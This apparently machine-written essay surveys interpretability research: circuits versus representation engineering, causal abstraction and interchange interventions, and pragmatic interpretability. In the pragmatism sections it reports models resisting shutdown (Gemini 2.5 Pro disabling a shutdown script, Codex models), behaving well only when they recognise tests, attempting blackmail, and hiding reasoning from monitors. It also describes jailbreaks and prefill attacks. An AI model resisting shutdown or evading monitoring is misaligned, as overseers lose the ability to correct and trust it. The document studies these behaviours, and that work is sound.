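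The list mixes different kinds of work. Barez and colleagues class saliency maps separately from mechanistic interpretability. The BERT and Chinchilla cases are stronger evidence against mechanistic interpretability, because they show explanations failing on new inputs, as some circuits did in Rai and colleagues' tests. But directions have the same problem, and Hendrycks and Hiscott do not judge representation engineering's own record by this standard.

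In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025) replies to sceptics of interpretability in general. Potts points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. This answers worries about access better than worries about size, because researchers can inspect every weight, but there are far too many to follow. Potts also argues that interpretability has already improved AI systems. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to better versions of state space models, an alternative to transformers.

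Potts largely concedes the point on safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. Potts would still invest in interpretability for the long term, because behavioural tests will eventually fall short.

A contributor to the forum thread *SAE vs. RepE* remains excited about finding all of a model's features without labels, but regards sparse autoencoders as only one way to do it.

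### What computes a direction and what reads it

The main objection to the top-down approach is that a direction can control a behaviour without explaining it. Some earlier part of the model has to write the concept into the residual stream and some later part has to act on it, and finding the direction doesn't identify either part. Zhijing Jin and Abir Harrasse say in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models* that an explanation should identify the computation responsible for a behaviour and predict how interventions will change it.

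Zou and colleagues found a direction for harmfulness in Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, that separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy. It stayed that accurate when they added a nonsensical string of text designed to defeat the model's safety training, but the model then refused only 16% of harmful instructions. Since they could still read harmfulness from the model, the failure lay elsewhere, and they could not locate it from the direction alone.

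Successful steering doesn't show how a vector changes behaviour, because many components read the residual stream. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out that a vector added there simultaneously changes which tokens attention heads attend to, what they copy and what the MLPs compute. Finding out which of these changes matter requires tracing the vector's effects through the model's components. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) does this for refusal, and finds that the vector acts mainly through what attention heads copy, through MLPs and through the final conversion to logits. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studies vectors that improve reasoning. In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector trained to be added after the last layer's attention worked as well as one trained to be added before it. This suggests that the vector bypasses attention, but the heads may contribute jointly in a way that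 tests of single heads miss.

Defenders of the top-down approach reply that not every explanation has to reach this level. Zou and colleagues accept that, in principle, neurotransmitters can explain human psychology and machine-level code can explain a program. But they doubt that these are useful ways to study either subject, and say that representation engineering is no more applied mechanistic interpretability than biology is applied chemistry. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that safety work can proceed without a mechanistic explanation, since developers can set an objective and then measure and adjust the model's representations directly. An experiment on the model Vicuna offers some support. Zou and colleagues strengthened whatever harmfulness signal each instruction already produced, which raised refusals under the same attack from 16% to 83% and lowered the share of harmless instructions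 the model followed from 98% to 92%.

The strength of this reply depends on whether concepts follow dependable rules at their own level. Ong and colleagues' results partly support the idea that they do. A single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse responses, explained about 64% of the variation in the effects of steering, so the side effects are far from random. But comparing directions was not enough to predict whether steering would strengthen or weaken another behaviour. Ong and colleagues had to estimate how a change at one layer affects a layer four or five further on, and then read the result with a probe. Without any steering, this gave the right answer for 68% to 78% of the large side effects they flagged. Their estimate describes part of the computation between circuits and behaviour, though it does not identify the circuits. Zou and colleagues themselves recommend research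 from both ends, with "staircases" between the levels.

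## The case for explanations at several levels

The "staircases" that Zou and colleagues recommend are based on the assumption that circuits and concepts describe the same system at different levels. Researchers who take this view see no need to choose between studying a model's parts and studying it as a whole. A description of a model's attention heads and a description of its honesty can both be correct, provided someone can explain how they are related and test that explanation.

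### Marr's levels and nested mechanisms

The neuroscientist David Marr set out the best-known scheme of levels in 1982. Marr separated three questions about any machine that processes information:

- Computational level: what does the machine compute, and why?
- Algorithmic level: what representations and steps does it use?
- Implementation level: how does the hardware carry out those steps?

In the Mary and John task, GPT-2 small computes which person should receive the drink. Its algorithm is the three-step procedure that Wang and colleagues found, and its implementation is a long series of matrix multiplications on a chip. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers already know essentially everything about a neural network's implementation; the gaps in their knowledge are about what the network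 computes and which algorithm it uses.

An explanation at the algorithmic level has to match the model's intermediate steps as well as its answers, a standard that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory faithfulness. Suppose a network adds three numbers by summing the first two and then adding the third. Someone who thinks it starts with the last two will predict every answer correctly but be wrong about how it works.

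Philosophers of science add that mechanisms can contain other mechanisms. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce some phenomenon. Each part's activity may have a mechanism of its own. A neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Likewise, a researcher can treat "copies the remaining name" as a single step in the Mary and John circuit or ask how the name movers' weights produce the copying.

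On this account no level is more mechanistic or more real than another, and the best one to study depends on what the researcher wants to predict or change. Williams and colleagues therefore reject Hendrycks and Hiscott's charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist. They also think the field undervalues behavioural evidence. Researchers need to describe a behaviour carefully before they can look for its mechanism, and odd failures help them choose between candidate mechanisms. To study refusal, for example, they could work out which harmless requests a model wrongly refuses before looking inside it.

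The case for explanations at several levels answers the objection that mechanistic explanations must start from the smallest parts, but it doesn't show that researchers can get from one level to the next. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that low-level explanations may be difficult or even impossible to turn into higher-level ones. They also note that people use whole systems, which may combine a model with tools, other models or special ways of choosing its output. Even a complete account of the model might not explain what such a system does.

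### Causal abstraction and the interchange intervention

Causal abstraction makes the relation between two levels precise enough to test. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) describe a three-stage method. The researcher first writes a high-level causal model, a small set of variables with rules for how some determine others, and then matches each variable to a location in the network. Finally, the researcher changes a variable in the high-level model, makes the matching change in the network, and checks whether both give the same output.

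Their example is a network that receives three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that it computes a + b, stores the result at some location L, and then adds c. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3, called the base, and gets 6. The researcher also runs it on 4 + 5 + 6, called the source, and saves the activations at L. The researcher then runs the base again, replacing the activations at L with the saved ones. If L stores a + b, it now contains 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12.

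This swap, called an interchange intervention, is the same operation as activation patching, but here the high-level model predicts the exact result. If L stored a + b but later layers did not use it, the output would stay at 6.

One successful swap is only weak evidence of what L stores. The table shows what the network should output, with 1 + 2 + 3 as the base, for several other things L might store.

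| Stored at L | Source 4 + 5 + 6 | Source 4 + 5 + 9 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| a + c | 10 + 2 = 12 | 13 + 2 = 15 |
| b + c | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 14 = 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 18 |

With 4 + 5 + 6 as the source, an output of 12 shows only that L stores the sum of some pair. With 4 + 5 + 9, it has to be a + b. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

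accuracy = (swaps where the network gives the high-level model's answer) / (all swaps tested)

The general definition covers any network L and high-level model H. It uses a map τ, which translates the network's state into values for H's variables, and a map ω, which translates changes to the network into changes to H. H is an abstraction of L if, for every change i that ω covers,

τ(L after change i) = H after change ω(i)

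In other words, changing the network and then translating gives the same result as translating and then changing the high-level model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone does not determine where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, also assigns each variable a separate set of network parts. The framework covers much of circuit research. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that tracing an input's effect through one set of neurons is equivalent to testing a high-level model with a single variable between input and output.

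### Variables spread across many neurons

A variable such as a + b rarely has neurons to itself. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes distributed alignment search, which looks for directions instead. It trains a rotation of the activation space until swapping values along a few of the new axes gives the answers the high-level model predicts. If the variable lies along one direction u of length 1, the swap is

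h′ = h + ((g − h) · u)u

where h is the base activation and g the source activation. In the past-tense example from the previous section, u was (0.8, 0.6). Swapping the tense of "She walked", at (7, 2), into "He talks", at (1, 2), gives (4.84, 4.88). The score for past tense becomes 2.9, exactly that of "She walked". Unlike steering, an interchange intervention copies the value from another input, and it leaves everything at right angles to u alone.

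Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used this method to test the addition hypothesis on GPT-2 small. They trained the model to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors, then tested each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4 the model kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 it had added all of them. Between those layers, a + b matched the model's behaviour on more swaps than the other two partial sums did, probably because the model can only attend backwards, so it can use a but not c when it processes b. But none of the partial sums matched on every swap.

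Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the model does different things on different inputs. They proposed combining several high-level models, each used for the inputs it fits, and leaving some inputs unexplained. A researcher can then choose how much accuracy to give up to explain more inputs. This combination was necessary even for a model trained specifically to add three small numbers. A single high-level model of refusal would have to cover far more varied inputs.

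### How the test can become too easy

One hypothesis in this experiment, that the layer stores the total a + b + c, scored perfectly at every layer, even the early ones, where the model had not added anything. A swap that carries over all three numbers separately changes the output to the source's total, just as swapping a stored total would. A perfect score can therefore support a high-level model that describes the wrong computation.

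Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a much more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not impose that restriction. If researchers may use any reversible map, however complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. For example, a network that adds b and c first would also count as one that adds a and b first.

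The proof assumes that each layer's activations still determine what the input was, and that for any given output, some setting of each layer's activations can produce it. A flexible enough map can then recover the relevant variable from both inputs. After the swap, its inverse can turn the result into activations that make the network output the predicted answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher wanted to find in the network.

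This problem also arises in practice. Sutter, Minder and colleagues ran experiments using sentences like the Mary and John ones and a high-level model with one variable, the order in which the names appear. With nonlinear maps, they got 100% accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. They also aligned the high-level model with two small trained models that could not do the task. With only linear maps, the fit was nearly perfect only once a model was fully trained.

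### Restricted maps, generalisation and simplicity

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, note that linear maps have been enough in studies of arithmetic, factual recall, grammar and several other tasks. They knew of no case where a pretrained large language model represented a causal variable nonlinearly, although other researchers had found nonlinear representations in small networks. Restricting the maps makes the test harder to pass, but it also assumes something about how models store information, which researchers want to find out.

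Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine an English model with one extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman but affects nothing. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Along a diagonal between the two, swapping in the value from a sentence about a woman can change the verb from "is" to "are". The test then wrongly suggests that the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural. The researchers trained maps that produced this false result in Pythia-1B, a real language model.

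They found a case that looked more plausible in two-digit addition, where the variable is whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so swapping "no carry" from the second into the first should give 81. Rotations had not revealed this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but with a slightly more flexible linear map, the researchers found a two-dimensional subspace where swaps strongly affected the answer in the predicted way. When they removed that subspace, however, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Backup components could have hidden some of the damage, as they did in the Mary and John task, but the model evidently has little need for this subspace when it adds.

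Sutter, Yao and colleagues also checked a variable that the model does use, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Ordinary singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions of the subspace that produced singular and plural verbs. In the two false cases, the ordinary prompts lay in a neutral region, and only the swap moved them out of it. Claims based on interchange interventions would be stronger if researchers routinely ran both this check and an ablation.

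Another reply is that a good abstraction should keep working on new inputs. The flexible maps in the names experiment worked on new sentences but mostly failed when the sentences contained new names. Generalisation is central to Geiger, Harding and Icard's account. They accept that even an unrestricted map shows that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because a researcher can use the map to control the network. But they deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does.

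Their example is a task with two pairs of pictures, one of shapes and one of faces. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm checks the shapes, checks the faces, and compares the results. Another checks the shapes but works out the answer directly from all four pictures. It never checks the faces separately, but anyone who knows its answer and its result for the shapes can infer whether the faces match. A suitable map can therefore make the second algorithm look like the first.

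Geiger, Harding and Icard think the difference matters because people want to know what a system will do next. If a child really compares the two pairs, and can tell up from down, the child should also manage a version with arrows instead of faces. The authors cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how models would do on altered versions of a task. A developer would want an account of refusal to help with the same kind of prediction. However, evidence from interventions alone does not support such predictions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that it supports claims about effects over a given set of prompts, such as an average change in token probabilities.

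A preference for simple algorithms may help with prediction, since there is some evidence that neural networks tend to learn compact solutions. It also lets researchers count some of a network's behaviour as mistakes. Suppose a network follows the picture algorithm except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. Adding this exception to the high-level model would make it fit perfectly, but leaving it out lets the researcher explain a wrong answer by saying that the network misrepresents that pair. However, researchers have not agreed on how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues note that researchers had the same argument about how complex a probe should be, and never settled it.

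### From small tasks to refusal and deception

The models in these studies have become much larger since 2021, but the behaviours studied are still narrow. Geiger, Lu and colleagues studied a version of BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 88% of the time on a difficult test, and its internal structure partly matched a high-level model based on logic. A weaker network, which scored 46%, did not match that model. According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), Wu and colleagues extended distributed alignment search to large language models in 2023, using the task of deciding whether a price lies between two others. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applied the approach to Llama's reasoning about concepts that repeat in a cycle, as months do.

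In all these tasks the answer is short and the researcher can write an algorithm for it in advance. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, note that the usual method is limited to behaviours that someone can already describe as an algorithm. They observe that interchange intervention accuracy uses only the high-level model's answers. In their own method, the researcher only has to list the possible answers and state which one each swap should produce. This method did about as well as the usual one on a standard benchmark, with tasks such as finding the position of the correct option in a four-choice question.

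For refusal, the list might contain only "refuse" and "comply". Researchers would then not have to guess the algorithm, but finding where a model stores its decision would not explain how it decides. They would also need a reliable way to sort long, differently worded replies into the two categories, because the method works from the probabilities of particular strings.

A fuller high-level model of refusal would need at least these variables:

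- whether the request is about something harmful
- what the user seems to intend
- whether the developer's instructions permit the topic
- whether the model will refuse.

Swapping internal states between prompts could distinguish a representation of the decision to refuse from a representation of the topic's harmfulness. Suppose the base prompt asks for a bread recipe and the source prompt asks how to make a bomb. Copying the decision to refuse from the source into the base should produce a refusal whatever the developer's instructions say. Copying only the topic's harmfulness should produce a refusal only if those instructions do not permit the topic.

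Some evidence already bears on which variables belong in the model. Harmfulness and the decision to refuse have to be separate variables, because Zou and colleagues could still read harmfulness from Vicuna under an attack that stopped most refusals. Intent may have little influence in some models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the open model OLMo refused only about 17% of requests with the most harmful intent, and attributes this to a refusal mechanism that responds to surface signs of harm.

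False variables for refusal also seem easy to find. A linear map could join a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests to one that makes the model refuse. The map could then pass the test even if refusal normally works some other way in the model.

The variables for deception are harder to define. Williams and colleagues give the standard philosophical view that to deceive is to intentionally cause someone else to have a false belief. Lying usually means asserting something one does not believe. A high-level model would therefore need to represent what the language model believes, what it expects the listener to believe, what it is trying to achieve and what it says. Deception could not be separated from error without the language model's beliefs, or from fiction or a joke without its goals and its expectations about the listener.

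In a simple case, the belief is that a claim is true or false, and the aim is to inform or to mislead. Swapping in the opposite belief or the opposite aim alone should reverse what the model says about the claim, and swapping in both should leave it unchanged. These predictions are precise, but testing them requires source prompts for which the researcher knows the value of each variable. Anyone can calculate a + b for an addition prompt, but no formula gives a model's beliefs or intentions, and philosophers still dispute whether it has any. Researchers could tell a model to mislead someone and use that run as the source, but they would be assuming that the model represents an instruction to deceive in the same way as an aim of its own.

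## The case for judging interpretability by its uses

A tested high-level model of deception may be a long way off, but developers have to decide now whether their language models are safe to release. Pragmatists about interpretability start from decisions like these. They choose a concrete safety problem, try the simplest method that might solve it, and compare the result with a baseline. They welcome any understanding that helps, but they don't aim for a full explanation.

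Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues published in December 2025, sets out the case for judging interpretability by its uses. Their team used to aim for near-complete reverse engineering of neural networks. It changed course partly because it was disappointed with its own and others' progress, and partly because newer models had begun to do things worth investigating, such as behaving differently during tests.

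The team now ties each project to a "North Star" and a "proxy task". A North Star is a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. Researchers usually can't study it directly because the systems don't exist yet. A proxy task is something they can measure today, such as suppressing that behaviour in one current model. They first try prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and design new methods only if these fail. They can also follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for a task that would confirm their findings, and normally move on if there isn't one.

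### Evaluation awareness and resistance to shutdown

The team's main example comes from Anthropic, where the rate of misaligned behaviour in alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's group made a steering vector for evaluation awareness from a single contrasting pair of prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple vector.

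How much researchers can learn from the 8% depends on what else the vector contains. If it includes something related to misalignment, subtracting the vector could cause the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. Google DeepMind raises this possibility but doubts that it happened here. This is worth checking every time because Ong and colleagues found that directions that worked as intended usually changed more than 20 other behaviours too. Researchers also can't judge a vector by whether the model stops mentioning tests. Several vectors had that effect on Sonnet 4.5 but, unlike the successful one, did not make it attempt blackmail.

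The DeepMind team investigated another case without needing the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in an environment that would shut it down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

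This explains the model's behaviour and correctly predicted what would stop it. It does not explain how the model weighed the two instructions, and it may not hold for other models. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

DeepMind's researchers came to value such tests through their work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activations from a few features. Accuracy improved, but they could not tell whether the features were becoming more useful. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the features on a practical problem.

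The researchers trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, text designed to get round a model's safety training, and counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, for instance because they only asked how many words a dangerous request contained. The classifiers were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with unfamiliar jailbreaks and disguises. The researchers expected a classifier that used only a few autoencoder features to do best on the new prompts, because an ordinary linear probe uses the whole activation vector and so has more chances to learn accidental patterns.

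They scored the classifiers by a standard measure:

AUROC = the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one

Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts, 1.0 on other prompts of the same kind and 0.999 on new kinds of prompt. Classifiers using a single feature could not fit the training prompts. Classifiers using about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new kinds. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

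One cause was that the autoencoder discarded relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on new ones. Beyond that, they could not tell whether the features were poor or whether harmful intent is not a combination of a few of the model's own concepts.

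The autoencoder did help find a flaw in the data. A feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two classes, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed such differences before the comparison, which probably also helped the linear probe. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found similar flaws with simpler methods. They also tested classifiers on many other datasets, where the ones built on autoencoder features rarely performed best. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recall that promising early results for autoencoders kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

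Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that DeepMind's experiment does not test how well autoencoders decompose a model, because even with a perfect decomposition, a classifier limited to a few features might not generalise better than a linear probe. Marks thinks a fairer test would let a person who understands the features choose which ones the classifier may use. Nanda replied that the team had changed its mind because of several failed applications and known defects in the features, and that this experiment was only one factor.

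Marks's objection limits what we can conclude about circuits from the result. The winning method, a probe, doesn't explain refusal either, because a model can comply with a request that the probe classifies as harmful, as Vicuna did under attack. A company can still use the probe to flag dangerous prompts, but explaining why the model complied requires another method.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

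Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from its former main aim of understanding models completely by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact to produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misalignment that models do not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also does basic research on how models think and generalise, including at other levels of abstraction.

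One reason is that a model's written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring the model than GPT-5.6 Sol's was. If more reasoning happens only in the activations, developers will need tools that inspect them directly. Lindsey also cites the need to anticipate how training will affect alignment and to investigate incidents such as models attacking real computer systems.

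These developments weaken one part of DeepMind's case. Reading the written reasoning was enough to solve the shutdown puzzle in 2025, but it will work less often if models write down less of their reasoning. Under the pragmatists' rule, researchers should then move on to more complicated methods. A commenter on "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability" had a similar worry about prefill attacks, in which a researcher forces a model's answer to begin with words such as "My secret plan is". These attacks may work partly because current models do not check for them, so a comparison on current models could favour a method that will fail on later ones.

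Monitoring also requires less than explanation does. A monitor only needs a signal that reliably accompanies misbehaviour, and its users may never learn why the two go together. They run the risk that the signal will stop tracking misbehaviour after further training. Investigating an incident is closer to asking how a behaviour arises, because investigators want to know what made the model act as it did.

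### Whether usefulness crowds out understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (Yogesh, 2026) argues that pragmatic research can end up neither teaching researchers how a model works nor improving their chosen measure. A project can do either without the other, and Yogesh expects the measure to take priority because improvement on it is easier to see. Projects that study a model's internals must then compete with methods that skip this extra effort. The projects that survive will be those that did better in that comparison, whether or not anyone learned anything from them.

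Yogesh's example is an NLA, a tool that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. Its developers acknowledge that they cannot tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that the tool might describe something the activation does not contain. Yogesh concludes that the tool does not explain the model mechanistically and may also mislead anyone who uses it as a monitor. Whether it misleads is easier to test, because developers can measure how often the descriptions are wrong in cases where they know the answer. A low error rate would make the tool useful, but it still would not explain the model mechanistically.

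The pragmatists had already answered that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Researchers who think a single direction controls refusal should be able to make the model comply with harmful requests by removing that direction. If they think they know why a model acts deceptively, they should be able to find a minimal change to the prompt that stops the deception. Google DeepMind also considers comparisons with rival methods less important when the aim is understanding, which partly answers the complaint about unfair competition.

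For example, one project that the team supervised studied what a model learns when developers train it to reason. The researchers suspected that the original model could already go back and correct itself but was bad at judging when to do so. They let the original model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, as they would expect if much of what the reasoning model had learned was when to backtrack.

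Such tests are hard to design, though. The team's first example of a task about understanding is a game in which researchers try to discover a goal secretly trained into a model. The players had the training data, and Marks, who worked on the game, notes that searching the data by meaning was a good baseline. A player could therefore do well without learning much about the model's internals. The DeepMind team acknowledges this weakness and also warns that a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a poor benchmark but miss strategic deception.

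Even with better tests, it would be hard to decide which research deserves support before anyone knows its use. Another commenter on DeepMind's post points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights and thinks some of the field should pursue it, though its members disagree about how much. The team believes researchers already do more of it than its value justifies, because they enjoy it, but admits it is hard to tell whether too many people work on ambitious reverse engineering.

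### Changes of priority as evidence about circuits

A team may abandon a goal because it is impossible, too slow or less urgent than something else. Google DeepMind calls ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and cannot rule out that it would succeed with more time. Nanda told Robert Wiblin in an interview that its most ambitious version is probably dead. Lindsey's reasons mainly concern what safety work needs now. Other researchers are more hopeful. Gao still defends full understanding as a goal, and Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers can study most neurons directly, without an autoencoder.

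The technical problems behind DeepMind's decision are better evidence than the decision itself. Autoencoders still reconstruct activations imperfectly, and larger ones keep finding concepts that smaller ones had left in the reconstruction error. Ablations are hard to interpret because models compensate for the damage, as GPT-2 small did in the Mary and John task. Most circuit methods explain one token, but important behaviours now often involve long reasoning, tools and several rounds of interaction.

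Partial explanations have had some success, even though all this counts against a complete explanation with present methods. Researchers supervised by the DeepMind team found autoencoder features that seemed to indicate whether a model could recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model produce an invented answer instead of "I don't know", or produce "I don't know" in response to a simple question. The features therefore help explain when a model makes things up, although the researchers found them without a full account of the model.

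Success with simpler methods doesn't show that circuits are unnecessary for explanation. Lindsey's team could suppress evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 without knowing how the model recognises a test. The DeepMind team itself classes that work as using a model's internals for control, not as interpretability.

The DeepMind team suspects that networks contain some legible structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that affect performance too. The pragmatists are betting that the legible part is often enough to act on and that they can ignore the rest or limit its effects. The bet is reasonable for someone diagnosing a failure that has already happened, because they can test the diagnosis on that case, but it is much riskier for someone trying to rule out failures on new inputs.

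## What biology and physics show about levels of description

Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas very accurately while ignoring almost everything its individual molecules do. If the messy part of a language model averaged out in the same way, the pragmatists could safely ignore it. Other positions rely on similar comparisons. Hendrycks and Hiscott point to weather forecasting, Zou and colleagues to biology and chemistry, and Olah to the gas laws. Such a comparison supports a claim about language models only if a model's parts relate to the whole the way parts do in the system used for comparison, and that relation differs a good deal among these examples.

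### Gas pressure and averaging

A gas exerts pressure because its molecules bounce off the walls of the container. Take a cubic box with sides of length L that holds N molecules of mass m. A molecule that hits a wall at speed vₓ bounces back at the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2mvₓ. It returns to that wall after crossing the box twice, which takes a time of 2L/vₓ. Its average force on the wall is therefore

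2mvₓ ÷ (2L/vₓ) = mvₓ²/L

Adding up the forces from all N molecules and dividing by the wall's area, L², gives the pressure:

P = Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/V

Here V is the volume of the box, and the angle brackets mean an average over all the molecules. The molecules have no preferred direction, so ⟨vₓ²⟩ is a third of the average squared speed, ⟨v²⟩. The average kinetic energy of a molecule, ½m⟨v²⟩, equals (3/2)kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Substituting this gives the ideal gas law:

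PV = NkT

This law does not depend on the path of any one molecule. *Prediction* (2010) notes that each molecule in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Pressure stays predictable because it depends on an average over many molecules, whose random deviations mostly cancel out. The relative deviation that remains shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of molecules. A cubic metre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules, so this deviation is less than one part in a trillion.

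This reduction works because physicks know what to average and when the average is valid. The molecules have to move almost independently, and the law fails when they attract each other strongly enough to condense into a liquid. No known quantity, averaged over a model's features or attention heads, gives its tendency to refuse. A model's parts also aren't interchangeable. The pressure of a gas doesn't measurably change if one molecule takes on another's velocity, but a name mover head would probably stop copying names if researchers gave it the weights of some other head.

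### Anderson on reduction and reconstruction

In *More Is Different*, the physicist P. W. Anderson (1972) accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws. But he denied that being able to reduce everything to those laws means being able to reconstruct the world from them. He argued that large systems behave in new ways, and that scientists need new concepts to understand them.

Anderson's simplest example is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The laws of quantum mechanics are the same for the pyramid and its mirror image, and the molecule turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Heavier molecules of the same shape do this more slowly or not at a measurable rate. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never do it, and those made by living things all spiral the same way. These molecules lack the symmetry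 of the laws that govern them, which physicists call broken symmetry. Broken symmetry also explains superconductivity, in which some materials carry electric current without resistance. Physicists found this explanation 30 years after they had all the fundamental laws they needed for it.

Anderson wrote that biology is not applied chemistry, and Zou and colleagues use the same comparison to defend studying concepts at their own level. Anderson's essay supports them on that point, but it doesn't count against looking for circuits. He thought that working down from a system to its parts could be very fruitful, citing the reduction of genetics to biochemistry. Most circuit research works in this direction, since researchers first observe a behaviour and then look for the parts responsible. Anderson's argument is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to use circuits to predict kinds of behaviour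 nobody has seen yet. Even for such predictions, the argument is only suggestive, because he doubted that simple physical systems offer a useful parallel to truly complex biological and cultural ones.

### Renormalisation

Renormalisation is a set of methods for finding which small-scale details still matter at a larger scale. In each step, physicists replace groups of small components with single larger ones, a process called coarse-graining, and then rescale the result to compare it with the original.

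A list of random numbers shows how this can make details disappear. Suppose the numbers are independent and come from the same distribution. Add them in pairs and divide each sum by √2, then do the same to the new list, and so on. Each step has these effects:

| Property of the distribution | Effect of one step | Physicists' term |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | grows by a factor of √2 | relevant |
| Variance | stays the same | marginal |
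| Skewness (how lopsided it is) | shrinks by a factor of √2 | irrelevant |

After 20 steps, each number combines about a million of the original numbers, and the skewness is about a thousandth of its original value. Distributions that started with very different shapes look almost the same apart from their mean and variance.

The parts of a magnet or a fluid interact, so the calculation is much harder, but small-scale details can disappear from the large-scale description there too. At certain transitions, a magnet and a fluid follow the same large-scale laws even though they are made of different things. Physicists call this universality. Olah and colleagues used the word differently, to mean the recurrence of similar features in different networks.

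Greenspan, Vaintrob and Teixeira (2025), in *Renormalization Roadmap*, proposed using these methods in interpretability. They distinguish the coarse-graining a network does as it learns or processes an input from the coarse-graining researchers do to understand it. They regard sparse autoencoders as an early attempt at the second kind. A small autoencoder might have one feature for scientists, while a larger one has separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Changing the autoencoder's size is therefore somewhat like changing a microscope's magnification, though researchers do not know whether the sizes they choose match any scale the model uses.

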